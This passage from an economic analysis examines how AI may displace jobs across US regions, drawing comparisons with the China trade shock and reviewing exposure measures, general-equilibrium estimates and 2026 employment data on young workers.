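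Early AI adoption in a city doesn't show whether the city will gain or lose jobs. Companies in San Jose are using AI in their own offices and also hiring people to build AI products, so the city could gain work that other places lose. A bank headquartered in New York could adopt AI there and lay off staff at a processing center in another state. To predict where jobs will go, researchers would need to know whose work each employer plans to replace and where those people live. Neither exposure scores nor national adoption surveys record this information.

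### Projections built on assumed adoption

Some researchers fill this gap with assumptions about how fast each region will adopt AI. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, project the exposure of 236 occupations to AI agents in five technology regions up to 2030. They multiply four numbers for each task: its importance to the job, how well AI can do it, how much of it an agent could complete without handing over to a person, and the region's level of adoption. They project that 93.2% of the occupations will pass their threshold for moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030.

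Gupta and Kumar chose an S-shaped adoption curve for each region, drawing on evidence such as patents, venture capital and business surveys. Their settings imply adoption levels of about 0.91 in the Bay Area and 0.69 in New York in 2030. Each curve applies to every occupation in its region, so any job scores about 1.3 times as high in the Bay Area as in New York. Because these regional differences are inputs to the projection, finding them in the output is not evidence that they exist.

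The 93.2% figure also sounds worse than it is. Moderate risk starts at a score of 0.35 and high risk at 0.65. Credit analysts, judges and sustainability specialists, which the study highlights for their high scores, reach only 0.43 to 0.47. The study does not cover computer occupations, though programmers are among the workers most likely to be using AI already.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrate a method that others could apply to real regions. They describe their data on 120 regions as an "illustrative calibration" and don't name the country or the places. In their tables, AI exposure goes with higher wages, and the benefit is somewhat larger in cities, but these results are not evidence that AI has raised wages anywhere.

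Digital Planet's figures are more grounded because they draw on real occupations, real places and data on how people use AI. They are still projections, and they differ sevenfold between the slow and fast adoption paths, so they depend heavily on the pace of adoption, which nobody has yet observed.

### Workers with few good alternatives

The typical highly exposed worker has a degree and a good salary, but the occupation group with the highest average exposure is administrative support. Manning and Aguirre score it at 0.525, compared with 0.400 for managers and professionals. They set out to measure how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs, which they call adaptive capacity.

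Their index combines four features of an occupation's workers:

- their typical savings, after subtracting unsecured debts and leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses
- the share who are 55 or older
- how similar their skills are to those that other occupations need, with more weight on large and growing occupations
- how densely packed with jobs the places are where they work

All four count equally, and each has some support from research on layoffs. For example, among workers who lost jobs in the Great Recession, those aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

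*Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, such as marketing management and financial analysis. Exposed workers tend to have more savings, which explains much of this. But 6.1 million workers are in occupations that combine high exposure with adaptive capacity in the bottom quarter, and about 86% of them are women.

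General office clerks and secretaries account for more than two-thirds of the 6.1 million. The total depends on the cutoff for adaptive capacity. Receptionists, insurance claims clerks, tax preparers and interpreters are all at about the 30th percentile, just above the cutoff, and including them would add 1.3 million people. In a version of the study published as a book chapter, Manning and Aguirre cover fewer occupations and count only 3.3 million vulnerable workers. The finding that clerical workers are the most vulnerable is more certain than either number.

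Mouchel and colleagues' newer exposure scores are lower for most groups, and office and administrative support fell more than most. If they are right, fewer clerks are at risk than the 2023 scores suggest. But their scores lean toward tasks people already use Claude for, and an employer could automate a clerk's work with specialized software that wouldn't appear in data on Claude use.

The places with the highest shares of vulnerable workers differ from those with the highest shares of exposed workers. Manning and Aguirre calculated the share of workers in the vulnerable occupations for 927 metropolitan areas and smaller towns. The share is only 2.9% in San Jose and 3.1% in Seattle, below the average of 3.9%. The highest shares, up to 6.9%, are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky.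 Universities and state governments employ many clerical staff.

Digital Planet also ranks some college towns high, but for a different reason. Places like Boulder and Ann Arbor have many researchers, programmers and writers, who score well on adaptive capacity. A forecast that college towns will suffer could therefore mean either that well-paid people will have to find new work or that secretaries with few savings will lose their jobs.

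Even this kind of vulnerability is fairly uniform across areas. In 90% of them, the share of vulnerable workers is between 3.1% and 5.2%. If half of all vulnerable workers lost their jobs, the worst-affected area would lose about 3.5% of its jobs directly, compared with 2% on average. That is well below the losses the most exposed factory towns faced.

### Would education still protect people?

The Economic Innovation Group expects well-paid, educated workers to cope with AI as they coped with Chinese imports. Other research on job loss has mixed findings on whether education helps. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages and high school dropouts lost 3%, perhaps because graduates had more training that was useful only to their old employer. They also cite a Swedish study that found the opposite.

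The measure of transferable skills has a related problem. It rates people as adaptable if their skills resemble those that other occupations need. Such skills help when a single employer closes, but much less when AI can do the tasks those occupations share.

Manning and colleagues accept this limit. Their index rests mainly on evidence from local layoffs and may be most informative when someone loses a job but related occupations remain stable. It also leaves out the loss of identity and purpose, the harm that worries Autor most. Savings would still help in a broad AI shock, since they give workers more time to find a new job whatever the cause of the layoff.

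### Call-center towns and outsourcing abroad

A place can depend on one office employer as heavily as Hickory depended on furniture. Brookings notes that generative AI threatens routine customer service, much of it done by women in call centers. Suppose that a commuting zone with 50,000 jobs has a call center with 3,000 employees. If their work scores 0.6 for AI exposure and all other local jobs score 0.25, the zone's average exposure is 0.06 × 0.6 + 0.94 × 0.25 = 0.271. That is only 8% higher than the 0.25 it would be without the call center. But if the owner replaced the staff with AI and closed the building, the zone would lose 6% of its jobs at once, before any effect on local shops and restaurants.

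A town that depends on one call center would be an exception to Autor's argument that AI will change jobs without putting industries out of business. The company might do better than ever while the town lost the whole site. The number of American towns in this position matters more for forecasting local damage than small differences in average exposure. Researchers could estimate it by counting the places where one or two office sites employ a large share of local workers in similar tasks.

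The closest parallels to the factory towns may be outside the United States. Some cities in India and the Philippines earn much of their income by answering calls and processing documents for foreign companies. If those companies switched to AI, the cities would lose outside income, as American manufacturing towns did when customers switched to Chinese goods. The productivity gains would go largely to companies and customers in other countries, so the Indian and Philippine governments could do less to make up for the loss through taxes and spending.

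The American scores measure this risk poorly. Lund and colleagues point out that the underlying database describes American jobs and has no separate category for the workers, many of them in poorer countries, who prepare data for AI systems. Researchers in Denmark and the United Kingdom had to match American occupations to their own national or international categories before using the scores, and the Danish study could include only occupations with a clear match. The match may be worse for outsourcing centers, where one person might spend all day on a task that occupies an American clerk for an hour a week.

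## National effects, speed and the gains from productivity

Studies that compare regions measure how much worse the more exposed regions did than others. They leave out any effect of a shock that was shared by all regions. Economists disagree about how large this shared effect was for Chinese imports. For AI, it could be most of the total effect, because AI exposure varies so little between regions.

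### What comparisons between regions leave out

For a place i, write the effect of a shock on jobs as

Job lossᵢ = a + b × Exposureᵢ

Here b is the extra loss for each unit of exposure, and a is the common effect, the loss that even a place with no exposure would suffer. If a is negative, the common effect adds jobs everywhere. Regional studies estimate b but can't estimate a, because many other things also change employment nationwide in the same years.

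Economists call this the missing intercept problem because *a* is the regression's intercept. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025), by the economist Brian Albrecht, gives examples of the shared effects that *a* can include. If the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates because factories are closing, borrowing gets cheaper even in cities that never had a factory. A weaker dollar or more government spending also affects every region.

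Suppose that AI exposure averages 0.30 across American cities and is 0.36 in the most exposed ones, which is 1.2 times the average. Suppose also that b is 20, so a city loses 0.2% of its jobs for each extra 0.01 of exposure. The table shows the results for three values of a.

| What else AI does nationally | a | Loss in an average city | Loss in the most exposed cities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
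| Nothing | 0 | 6.0% | 7.2% | 1.2 points |
| Creates new jobs everywhere | −6 | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2 points |
| Reduces spending everywhere | +3 | 9.0% | 10.2% | 1.2 points |

A regional study would find the same gap of 1.2 points whether the country had lost no jobs or 9% of them. Even if a were zero, the gap would equal only 17% of the loss in the most exposed cities. If exposure were as concentrated as it was for Chinese imports, where the top ten zones had 5.8 times the average, the gap would equal 83% of that loss.

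Small differences in exposure also make b harder to estimate. Other things equal, halving the spread of exposure doubles the margin of error.

Workers who find new jobs can also distort the comparison. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) notes that the measured decline grows when displaced workers move into less exposed occupations. If two occupations have 100 workers each and 10 people move from the more exposed one to the other, the gap becomes 20 jobs even though nobody is out of work.

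Comparing regions can even make a national loss look like a gain. The economist Benjamin Moll's slides on the *Missing Intercept* give the example of government spending that leaves output unchanged in the regions that receive it and lowers output elsewhere. The spending would appear to have raised output in the regions that received it. Likewise, a city with many AI companies could seem to prosper from AI when it had only held steady while other cities declined.

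### Did the jobs move or disappear?

In *The Real Story of the China Shock*, Heckman and Fang object to the China shock research, arguing that new service jobs, especially on the West Coast and in the Northeast, mostly offset the factory jobs lost in the Midwest and South. They also cite research on supply chains that found a slight rise in total US employment from 2000 to 2007, with an average net gain of 1.27% per region.

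Those who claim that jobs moved are right that the regional losses don't add up to a national total. But their claim is also about the national total, so comparisons between regions can't establish it either.

Their account of service jobs closely matches the findings of *The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024), which compared commuting zones from 1997 to 2007. On average, zones with more exposure to Chinese imports gained enough service jobs to offset the factory jobs they lost. About 40% of the lost factory jobs came from plants that stayed open but switched their main activity to services such as research, management or wholesale. Well-educated zones gained more jobs than they lost, while services barely made up for the losses in less-educated zones with many factories.

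These are still relative effects. They suggest that exposure helped educated zones grow faster than less exposed ones, but they don't show that jobs lost in Hickory reappeared in Seattle. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for links between regions. Their results also differ from those of Autor and colleagues, who found no such gain in service jobs by 2007. Bloom and colleagues trace the difference to how each team classified industries, measured import penetration and chose a starting year.

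To estimate *a*, economists need a general equilibrium model, which describes how wages, prices, trade and employment affect each other across the whole economy. In *Trade with Nominal Rigidities*, Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vasquez (2022) show how much the national estimate depends on *a*. They start with the finding that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.77 percentage points. Average exposure was $2,630 per worker, so the predicted loss is 0.77 × 2.63, or about 2.0 points. In a population of 220 million, that is 4.4 million jobs.

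This calculation assumes that a is zero. In their model a is −1.75, so a place with no exposure would have gained 1.75 points of employment. The net loss is then 2.0 − 1.75 = 0.25 points, or about 550,000 jobs. The full model gives a net loss of 470,000 jobs by 2007, followed by net gains in the long run.

The 4.4 million figure is probably too high even if a is zero, because the $2,630 appears to be a ten-year rate. The actual rise over the seven years to 2007 was $1,839 per worker, which would give about 3.1 million jobs.

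Job losses occur in this model because wages can fall by only about 2% a year. If Chinese competition reduces demand for workers faster than wages can fall, some people can't find work until wages have adjusted.

In *General Equilibrium Effects in Space*, Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2023) estimate a much larger total. They found that employment and wages grew more slowly in zones near others that faced heavy import competition. In their model, a region that loses industry buys less from its neighbors, and its remaining firms lose some of the productivity they gained from being near other firms. At the other extreme, Albrecht cites work by Spencer Lyon and Michael Waugh, who estimate that trade with China added jobs once they allow for a national change in how many people want to work. They acknowledge that regional data cannot show how large that change was.

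| Estimate | Assumption about the rest of the economy | Change in US jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Regional effect scaled up | Places with no exposure neither gained nor lost | −4.4 million, 2000 to 2007 |
| Adão and colleagues | Losses spread to neighboring regions | About −3 million, 1990 to 2007 |
| Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues | Places with no exposure gained, but wages fell slowly | −0.47 million by 2007, with gains later |
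| Lyon and Waugh | The number of people who want to work responds nationally | About +1.5 million |

Adão and colleagues point out that older models predicted far smaller differences between regions than researchers observed, which is a good reason to distrust those models' national totals. But reproducing the regional differences isn't enough to make a model's national total reliable. Their own model and the one by Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues both do so fairly well, yet one total is about six times the other. The models cover different periods, which explains only part of the gap.

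Autor and colleagues conclude in *Places versus people* that their long-run results fit best with models in which few people move and joblessness persists. Employment rates in exposed places were probably still low in 2019, which fits less well with a model in which employment recovers once wages adjust. Trade with China therefore more likely reduced total employment than raised it in the 2000s, but the evidence does not rule out Heckman and Fang's view.

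### What the country gained from cheaper goods

In most models, the United States as a whole gained slightly from Chinese trade. The average gain is 0.20% of real income in the model by Caliendo and colleagues, where workers can move between states, and 0.22% in another model where workers cannot leave their region. Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.31% if wages adjust freely and 0.23% if they fall slowly. In their earlier draft, *Trade with Nominal Rigidities* (2020), slow wage adjustment eliminated about two-thirds of the national gain and turned gains into losses in 18 states.

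Research on prices suggests larger benefits. Jaravel and Sager (2019), in *What are the Price Effects of Trade?*, estimate that each additional percentage point of import penetration lowered consumer prices by 1.91%. They calculate that consumers gained about $400,000 for each job displaced, and their research brief gives a range of $288,147 to $477,555, depending on the method.

The country gained less than these figures imply. Prices fell mainly because American producers accepted lower profit margins, and that part of the consumers' gain was a loss to the owners of those firms.

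Cheaper goods reach shoppers in nearly every region, so regions share most of the benefit. Workers who lose their jobs also pay lower prices, but the savings make up for little of their lost pay. The 2021 China shock study compared local income losses with the national gains. If the average gain was 0.22%, 223 commuting zones with about a third of the population were worse off. If it was 1.25%, a figure based on Jaravel and Sager's estimate of the price effect, 82 zones with 6.3% of the population were still worse off. The country as a whole can therefore gain from trade while tens of millions of people live in places that lose.

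### When automation saves jobs

Autor contrasts a shock to competition with a gain in productivity. A furniture company that lost its customers to Chinese producers had less money to pay anyone, while an insurer that automates its claims department keeps its customers and serves them at lower cost.

The insurer's gain can lead to new jobs. If it lowers its prices, it may sell more policies and need more staff for the work that AI can't do. Customers who pay less can spend the difference on other things. Over time, companies may also create kinds of work that nobody does today.

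The Economic Innovation Group notes that employment in an automated occupation can rise if customers respond strongly enough to lower prices. A simple formula shows how strongly they must respond:

Jobs after ÷ jobs before = (1 − s) × (1 − p)^(−ε)

Here s is the share of labor that AI saves on each unit of output, and p is the fall in price. The elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

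Suppose wages are 60% of a firm's costs, AI halves the labor needed, and the AI costs nothing. Total costs fall by 30%. If the firm passes on the whole saving and the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 1, it keeps 0.5 × 0.7^(−1) = 71% of its jobs. To keep them all, it must double its sales, which requires an elasticity of about 1.9. If it passes on only half the saving, the price falls by 15% and the elasticity must be about 4.3.

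Jobs are therefore safest where wages make up most of the cost, competition forces firms to cut prices, and many people have gone without the service because it was too expensive. Legal advice might meet these conditions, but tax preparation probably would not, since a household files one federal return a year no matter how little the preparation costs.

Early adopters can give a misleading picture of this process. Albrecht describes a model by Robert Minton and Casey Mulligan in which some firms become more productive and take in more revenue than their rivals. If every firm makes the same improvement, the price falls further, and the whole industry may earn less than before. An accounting firm in Columbus that adopts AI early might hire more people because it wins clients from firms in Cleveland. Its hiring is weak evidence of how many accountants Ohio will need once all of its firms use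 AI.

The trade record offers limited support for Slok's argument that cheap inputs help other firms hire. Adão and colleagues found that zones that bought more of the goods whose imports were growing fast, including parts and materials, did not gain jobs or wages relative to other zones. The benefits may have been spread too evenly for a regional comparison to detect.

New kinds of work are even harder to forecast for a particular place. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026), notes that 60% of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. But those occupations emerged over more than 80 years, and Cook warns that AI may displace workers before it creates new jobs. There is also no reason to expect cybersecurity jobs to appear in the cities that lose claims-processing jobs.

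### Where the savings go

Suppose an insurer uses AI to replace 50 people who each earn $60,000 at an office in a small city. The local payroll falls by $3 million a year. The insurer pays $500,000 of that to an AI supplier in San Francisco and divides the other $2.5 million between lower premiums and higher profits. If 1% of its policyholders and shareholders live in the city and benefit in proportion, its residents get back $25,000 a year.

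When automation shifts income from a city's workers to people across the country, the country keeps the income, but the city's restaurants and shops lose customers. A regional study would detect the city's loss and miss most of the gain elsewhere. The evidence on industrial robots fits this pattern, since wage income fell in the places that adopted them and other local income did not rise.

San Jose, by contrast, might lose many office jobs but receive a large share of the profits, because founders, investors and highly paid AI staff live there. Their spending would support local builders, waiters and teachers, but it would not replace the wages of laid-off programmers.

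Gardels argues that the gains from AI will increasingly go to the owners of capital. Wealthy owners usually save a larger share of extra income than office workers do, so this shift could also reduce total spending. The common effect would then include job losses in businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

### Would lower interest rates help?

The Economic Innovation Group expects the Federal Reserve to help more in a national slump than it helped factory towns. The Fed can lower interest rates, which encourages people and businesses to spend and could offset some of the job losses that all places share.

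In February 2026, two Federal Reserve governors gave reasons to doubt that cutting interest rates would reduce unemployment. Lower rates work when an economy has slack, meaning that it could produce more if people spent more. Cook said that unemployment could rise during a productivity boom even without slack. Rate cuts might then push up inflation instead of reducing unemployment.

Michael Barr, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), said that interest rates can help in an ordinary downturn but can't reverse a lasting fall in demand for many kinds of jobs. Officials might also struggle to tell the two apart as they happen. Barr doubted that the AI boom would be a reason to cut rates, since companies are borrowing heavily to invest in AI. Cook saw a possible reason for lower rates later, if more income goes to people who are already well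 off.

How much the Federal Reserve could do depends on why people are out of work. If laid-off analysts stop eating out and restaurants then lay off waiters, lower interest rates could save some of the waiters' jobs, but they would not make employers want human analysts again. The Economic Innovation Group's argument is therefore stronger for secondary losses like the waiters' jobs than for jobs lost directly to AI. Lower rates would also do little to close the gap between cities, because they help less exposed places too.

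### How quickly AI could displace workers

Americans lose about 30 million jobs a year to layoffs and business closures, according to the Economic Innovation Group, and in most years the country absorbs this without high unemployment. Digital Planet's central forecast of 9.3 million jobs lost over two to five years would add 1.9 to 4.7 million a year, an increase of 6% to 16%. That looks manageable if employers are hiring. But Barr said that job creation had been near zero in 2025 and low hiring and few layoffs had left the labor market vulnerable to a shock.

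The speed of automation affects who bears the loss. Suppose that 3% of an occupation's workers retire each year and that AI reduces the need for workers by 25%. If the reduction takes ten years, about 26% retire in that time, so employers can just stop hiring. If it takes two years, only 6% retire, and employers must lay off another 19%. The slower reduction still does harm, because no young person can enter the occupation for ten years. Similarly, young people accounted for more than half of the decline in manufacturing jobs in trade-exposed places.

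The Economic Innovation Group doubts that AI could displace millions of workers suddenly, partly because data center construction is slow. The group adds that the prices of information processing equipment have risen at their fastest pace since 1959. Barr thinks AI could stall for lack of electricity or capital, and cites an estimate that companies will need to issue $1 trillion in new debt over five years to pay for the investment.

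Scarce hardware limits how much work AI can do at once, but it may limit job losses less than it seems. If newer models need less computing for the same task, existing data centers can replace more people. Companies would also tend to use scarce computing where it saves the most money, often by replacing well-paid staff. A shortage could therefore concentrate the early losses in cities like San Jose while reducing the national total. Even if the hardware build-out took five years, it would be faster than the growth of Chinese imports, which lasted almost two decades.

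AI's abilities have improved much faster than Chinese industry did. The best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index, which is built from real freelance projects, rose from 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025 to 41.3% in Anthropic's November 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.2.

The score does not measure the share of workers that AI could replace. An agent that fails on most projects still needs someone to check its work. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over, because the client has already written down what the job requires. Employees often have to work out the requirements themselves and deal with colleagues and customers.

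Companies may take much longer to reorganize than AI takes to improve. Barr reports that 17% of American businesses were using AI in December 2025, as were about 30% of those with more than 250 employees. In another survey, most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

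The comparison with electricity is less reassuring for work that companies already buy by the project. A firm that pays freelancers or an agency for translation, design or bookkeeping can give the next assignment to an AI agent without redesigning its operations. Places that depend on outsourced office work could therefore lose jobs quickly, even if most employers adopt AI slowly.

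## What employment data show about AI displacement so far

By late 2026, AI had not visibly reduced total employment in the United States. Employment had weakened among young people in highly exposed occupations, but researchers disagree about how much of that is due to AI. Very few studies have measured regional effects, and current data would probably reveal only large ones.

### Total employment in late 2026

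American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put unemployment at only 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

Unemployment fell partly because fewer people were in the labor force. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so the number with jobs hardly changed.

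After the China shock, most people who lost work in exposed places stopped looking for it, so unemployment figures excluded them. National data for 2026 show little sign of this. In November, 59.3% of adults had a job, about the same share as in January, and the number who wanted work but were not looking for it fell by 547,000 that month.

These totals cannot separate AI's effect from other causes. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. AI also creates some jobs while companies build the equipment for it. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

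### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of losses comes from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that used ADP throughout the period, and divided occupations into fifths by the 2023 exposure scores.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

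Employers mainly hired fewer young people and did not lay off more of them. Much of the decline in factory work after the China shock happened the same way. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people tend to have Claude do tasks for them rather than help them do the tasks themselves.

The 19% figure probably overstates the national shortfall. ADP's clients are larger than average, and in the American Community Survey, a large yearly census survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 percentage points (95% range from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain), compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The estimates differ most for education, health care and public administration. They are close for professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points, so the evidence of a decline is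 much stronger for those services than for the whole economy.

Other data show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used government records from employers and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed industries. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also found declines only among younger workers. Fewer people were moving into these jobs from outside the labor force, which suggests the effect on national unemployment has been slight.

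Job counts don't show changes in what people do at work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* found that average AI exposure in job postings fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, a shift in hiring toward less exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and employers rewriting the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39%. The rewriting of tasks fits Autor's prediction that AI would alter jobs more than eliminate them.

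### Other explanations for the decline

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, so the rise is an obvious alternative explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms with records since 2018 and added controls one at a time. The table shows the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

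| Control | Gap by June 2026 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Suitability for remote work | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, because the occupations they affect most, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected offices. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

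Controlling for education halves the gap, but the data don't show whether the lower figure is more accurate. If AI is good at what people learn in college, the control removes part of AI's real effect. If graduates were struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower figure is closer to the truth.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI alone. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganized their work around it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that once they account for firm-wide changes, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They attribute at least part of the earlier decline to causes other than AI.

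Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. But by November 2022 they were back to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, and the gap kept widening for more than three years after that.

Some economists blame AI less than a general hiring slump, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, calls low hiring a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. CIO Dive reports that two economists, Rodgers and Kassens, linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. That share doesn't measure how many people AI replaced, since employers who want AI skills may still be hiring.

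Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should give better evidence than comparing occupations by their exposure to AI, but the results of firm comparisons also conflict. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, cite an American study in which firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring and a Danish study in which the decline among young workers was no greater at workplaces that encouraged AI use.

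### The same pattern in earlier downturns

Meng and Chen tested whether young workers in these jobs had lost ground before generative AI existed. They used the same employer records as Tucker and compared the recent period with the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermaths. In each period they calculated

Relative change = (young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other)

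where each term is the change in the logarithm of employment. "Young" means ages 22 to 24, "older" means 35 to 44, and "exposed" means the fifth of industries with the highest AI exposure scores. Subtracting the older workers' gap removes changes that raised or lowered both age groups' employment in the same proportion. A shock to one industry can still affect the result if young and older workers are spread differently across the exposed industries. The table converts the results to percentages, using the 21 states with data for all three periods.

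| Employment change | 2001 and aftermath | 2008–2009 and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative change for young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row is almost the same in all three periods. A relative decline of about 16% among young workers in exposed industries is not by itself evidence of an AI effect, because similar declines happened twice without AI.

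But there was no recession after 2022, and older workers in exposed industries did not lose jobs as they had in the earlier periods. In periods without a downturn, the relative change normally stayed between about −8% and +9%. Young people's opportunities in these industries have shrunk as much as they usually do in a recession, and AI remains a plausible part of the cause.

Meng and Chen also looked for the decline in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. They found almost none from November 2022 to June 2025. From July 2025 to September 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was about 12% lower than expected, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 21%. The number of young people in those jobs had not fallen, but their employment in other occupations had grown by 8%. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation,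 state and month equal weight, the estimate shrank to 2% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Their work also complicates the claim that the decline comes from reduced hiring. A temporary worker who starts in January and leaves in February counts as both a hire and a departure. Hiring accounts for about 62% of the relative change in the recent period when researchers exclude such workers, but departures account for about 81% when they include them. Without records of employers' decisions, it is hard to tell whether firms only hired fewer people or also let recent hires go.

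### What the studies finding no effect rule out

Most studies of workers of all ages, including the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) and work by the Budget Lab at Yale, have found no clear loss of employment in exposed occupations. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data to mid-2026, compared occupations whose AI exposure grew by different amounts. Employment was 1.9% lower for each additional standard deviation of growth in exposure, but the 95% range runs from a loss of about 4.6% to a gain of 1%.

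A result like this could mean that AI has had no effect or that the data are too imprecise to detect one. *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen 2026), first posted in March 2026 and revised in November, calculates how large a loss such results can rule out.

In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their total working hours. That is about 3.6 hours saved for every ten hours of AI use. In the extreme case where employers turned all of the saved time into job cuts, 2.3 to 3.6 million of about 165 million jobs would be lost.

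They then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison with data up to early 2026. Employment in more exposed occupations had grown by 1.3% relative to less exposed ones, but the 95% range ran from a 5% loss to an 8% gain. On their assumptions, if employers had turned all the time saved by AI into job cuts, the relative loss would have been about 4.5%, just inside that range. The comparison therefore can't rule out either that employers had already cut a job for every job's worth of time saved or that AI had raised employment.

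The result is close to the threshold for ruling out the extreme case. In an earlier version, one variant of the test did rule it out, but that finding no longer held when Meng and Chen ran many more simulations. A separate comparison of 686 occupations would have to be two to three times as precise to rule out the extreme case.

The calculation assumes that AI saves time in proportion to each occupation's measured use, which nobody has verified. It also doesn't show that large job losses are likely. Workers may use the time they save to do other tasks or improve their work, and employers rarely fire someone because a task got 2% faster. But these studies don't support headlines announcing that AI has had no effect on jobs.

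### Evidence from regions

The payroll study has the most recent regional evidence. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. The decline was about 19% in the states that use Claude most and smallest in the states that use it least.

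This is what we would expect if AI were responsible, but it isn't strong evidence that AI is the cause. States with heavy AI use also have many technology workers, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that leaving out technology firms barely changes their national result, which makes those cutbacks a less likely explanation but doesn't settle the regional question. Four large regions are also far too few for the kind of comparison economists made for Chinese imports.

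Bonfiglioli et al. (2024) come closest to the research on import competition. They compared American commuting zones between 2000 and 2020, measuring AI exposure by the growth of jobs in AI-related professions. By that measure, AI spread fastest in places such as Boston, Seattle and Boulder, according to Economic Policy's *AI adoption and jobs*. Zones with more AI exposure had lower employment growth, mostly because of losses in services. Low-skilled and production workers lost the most, while top earners and people in science and technology gained.

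To isolate AI's effect, Bonfiglioli et al. combined each zone's initial mix of industries with the national growth of AI jobs in those industries. Studies of Chinese imports used a similar method, but with foreign growth figures instead of American ones. Relying on American figures is an important weakness, because an American industry might hire AI specialists for the same reasons that it was cutting other staff. The study's data also end before ChatGPT's release, and earlier AI systems did different work.

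Evidence from abroad is thinner. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) compares the city's neighborhoods using job advertisements. It finds that each standard deviation of AI exposure lowered wages by about 17.5% in 2023. The study checks that exposed neighborhoods were not already following a different trend, but a drop this large within a year of ChatGPT's release is hard to attribute to AI alone. Bagnoli (2026) found declines of similar size in exposed American and European jobs after accounting for changes at individual firms, but did not compare regions within Europe.

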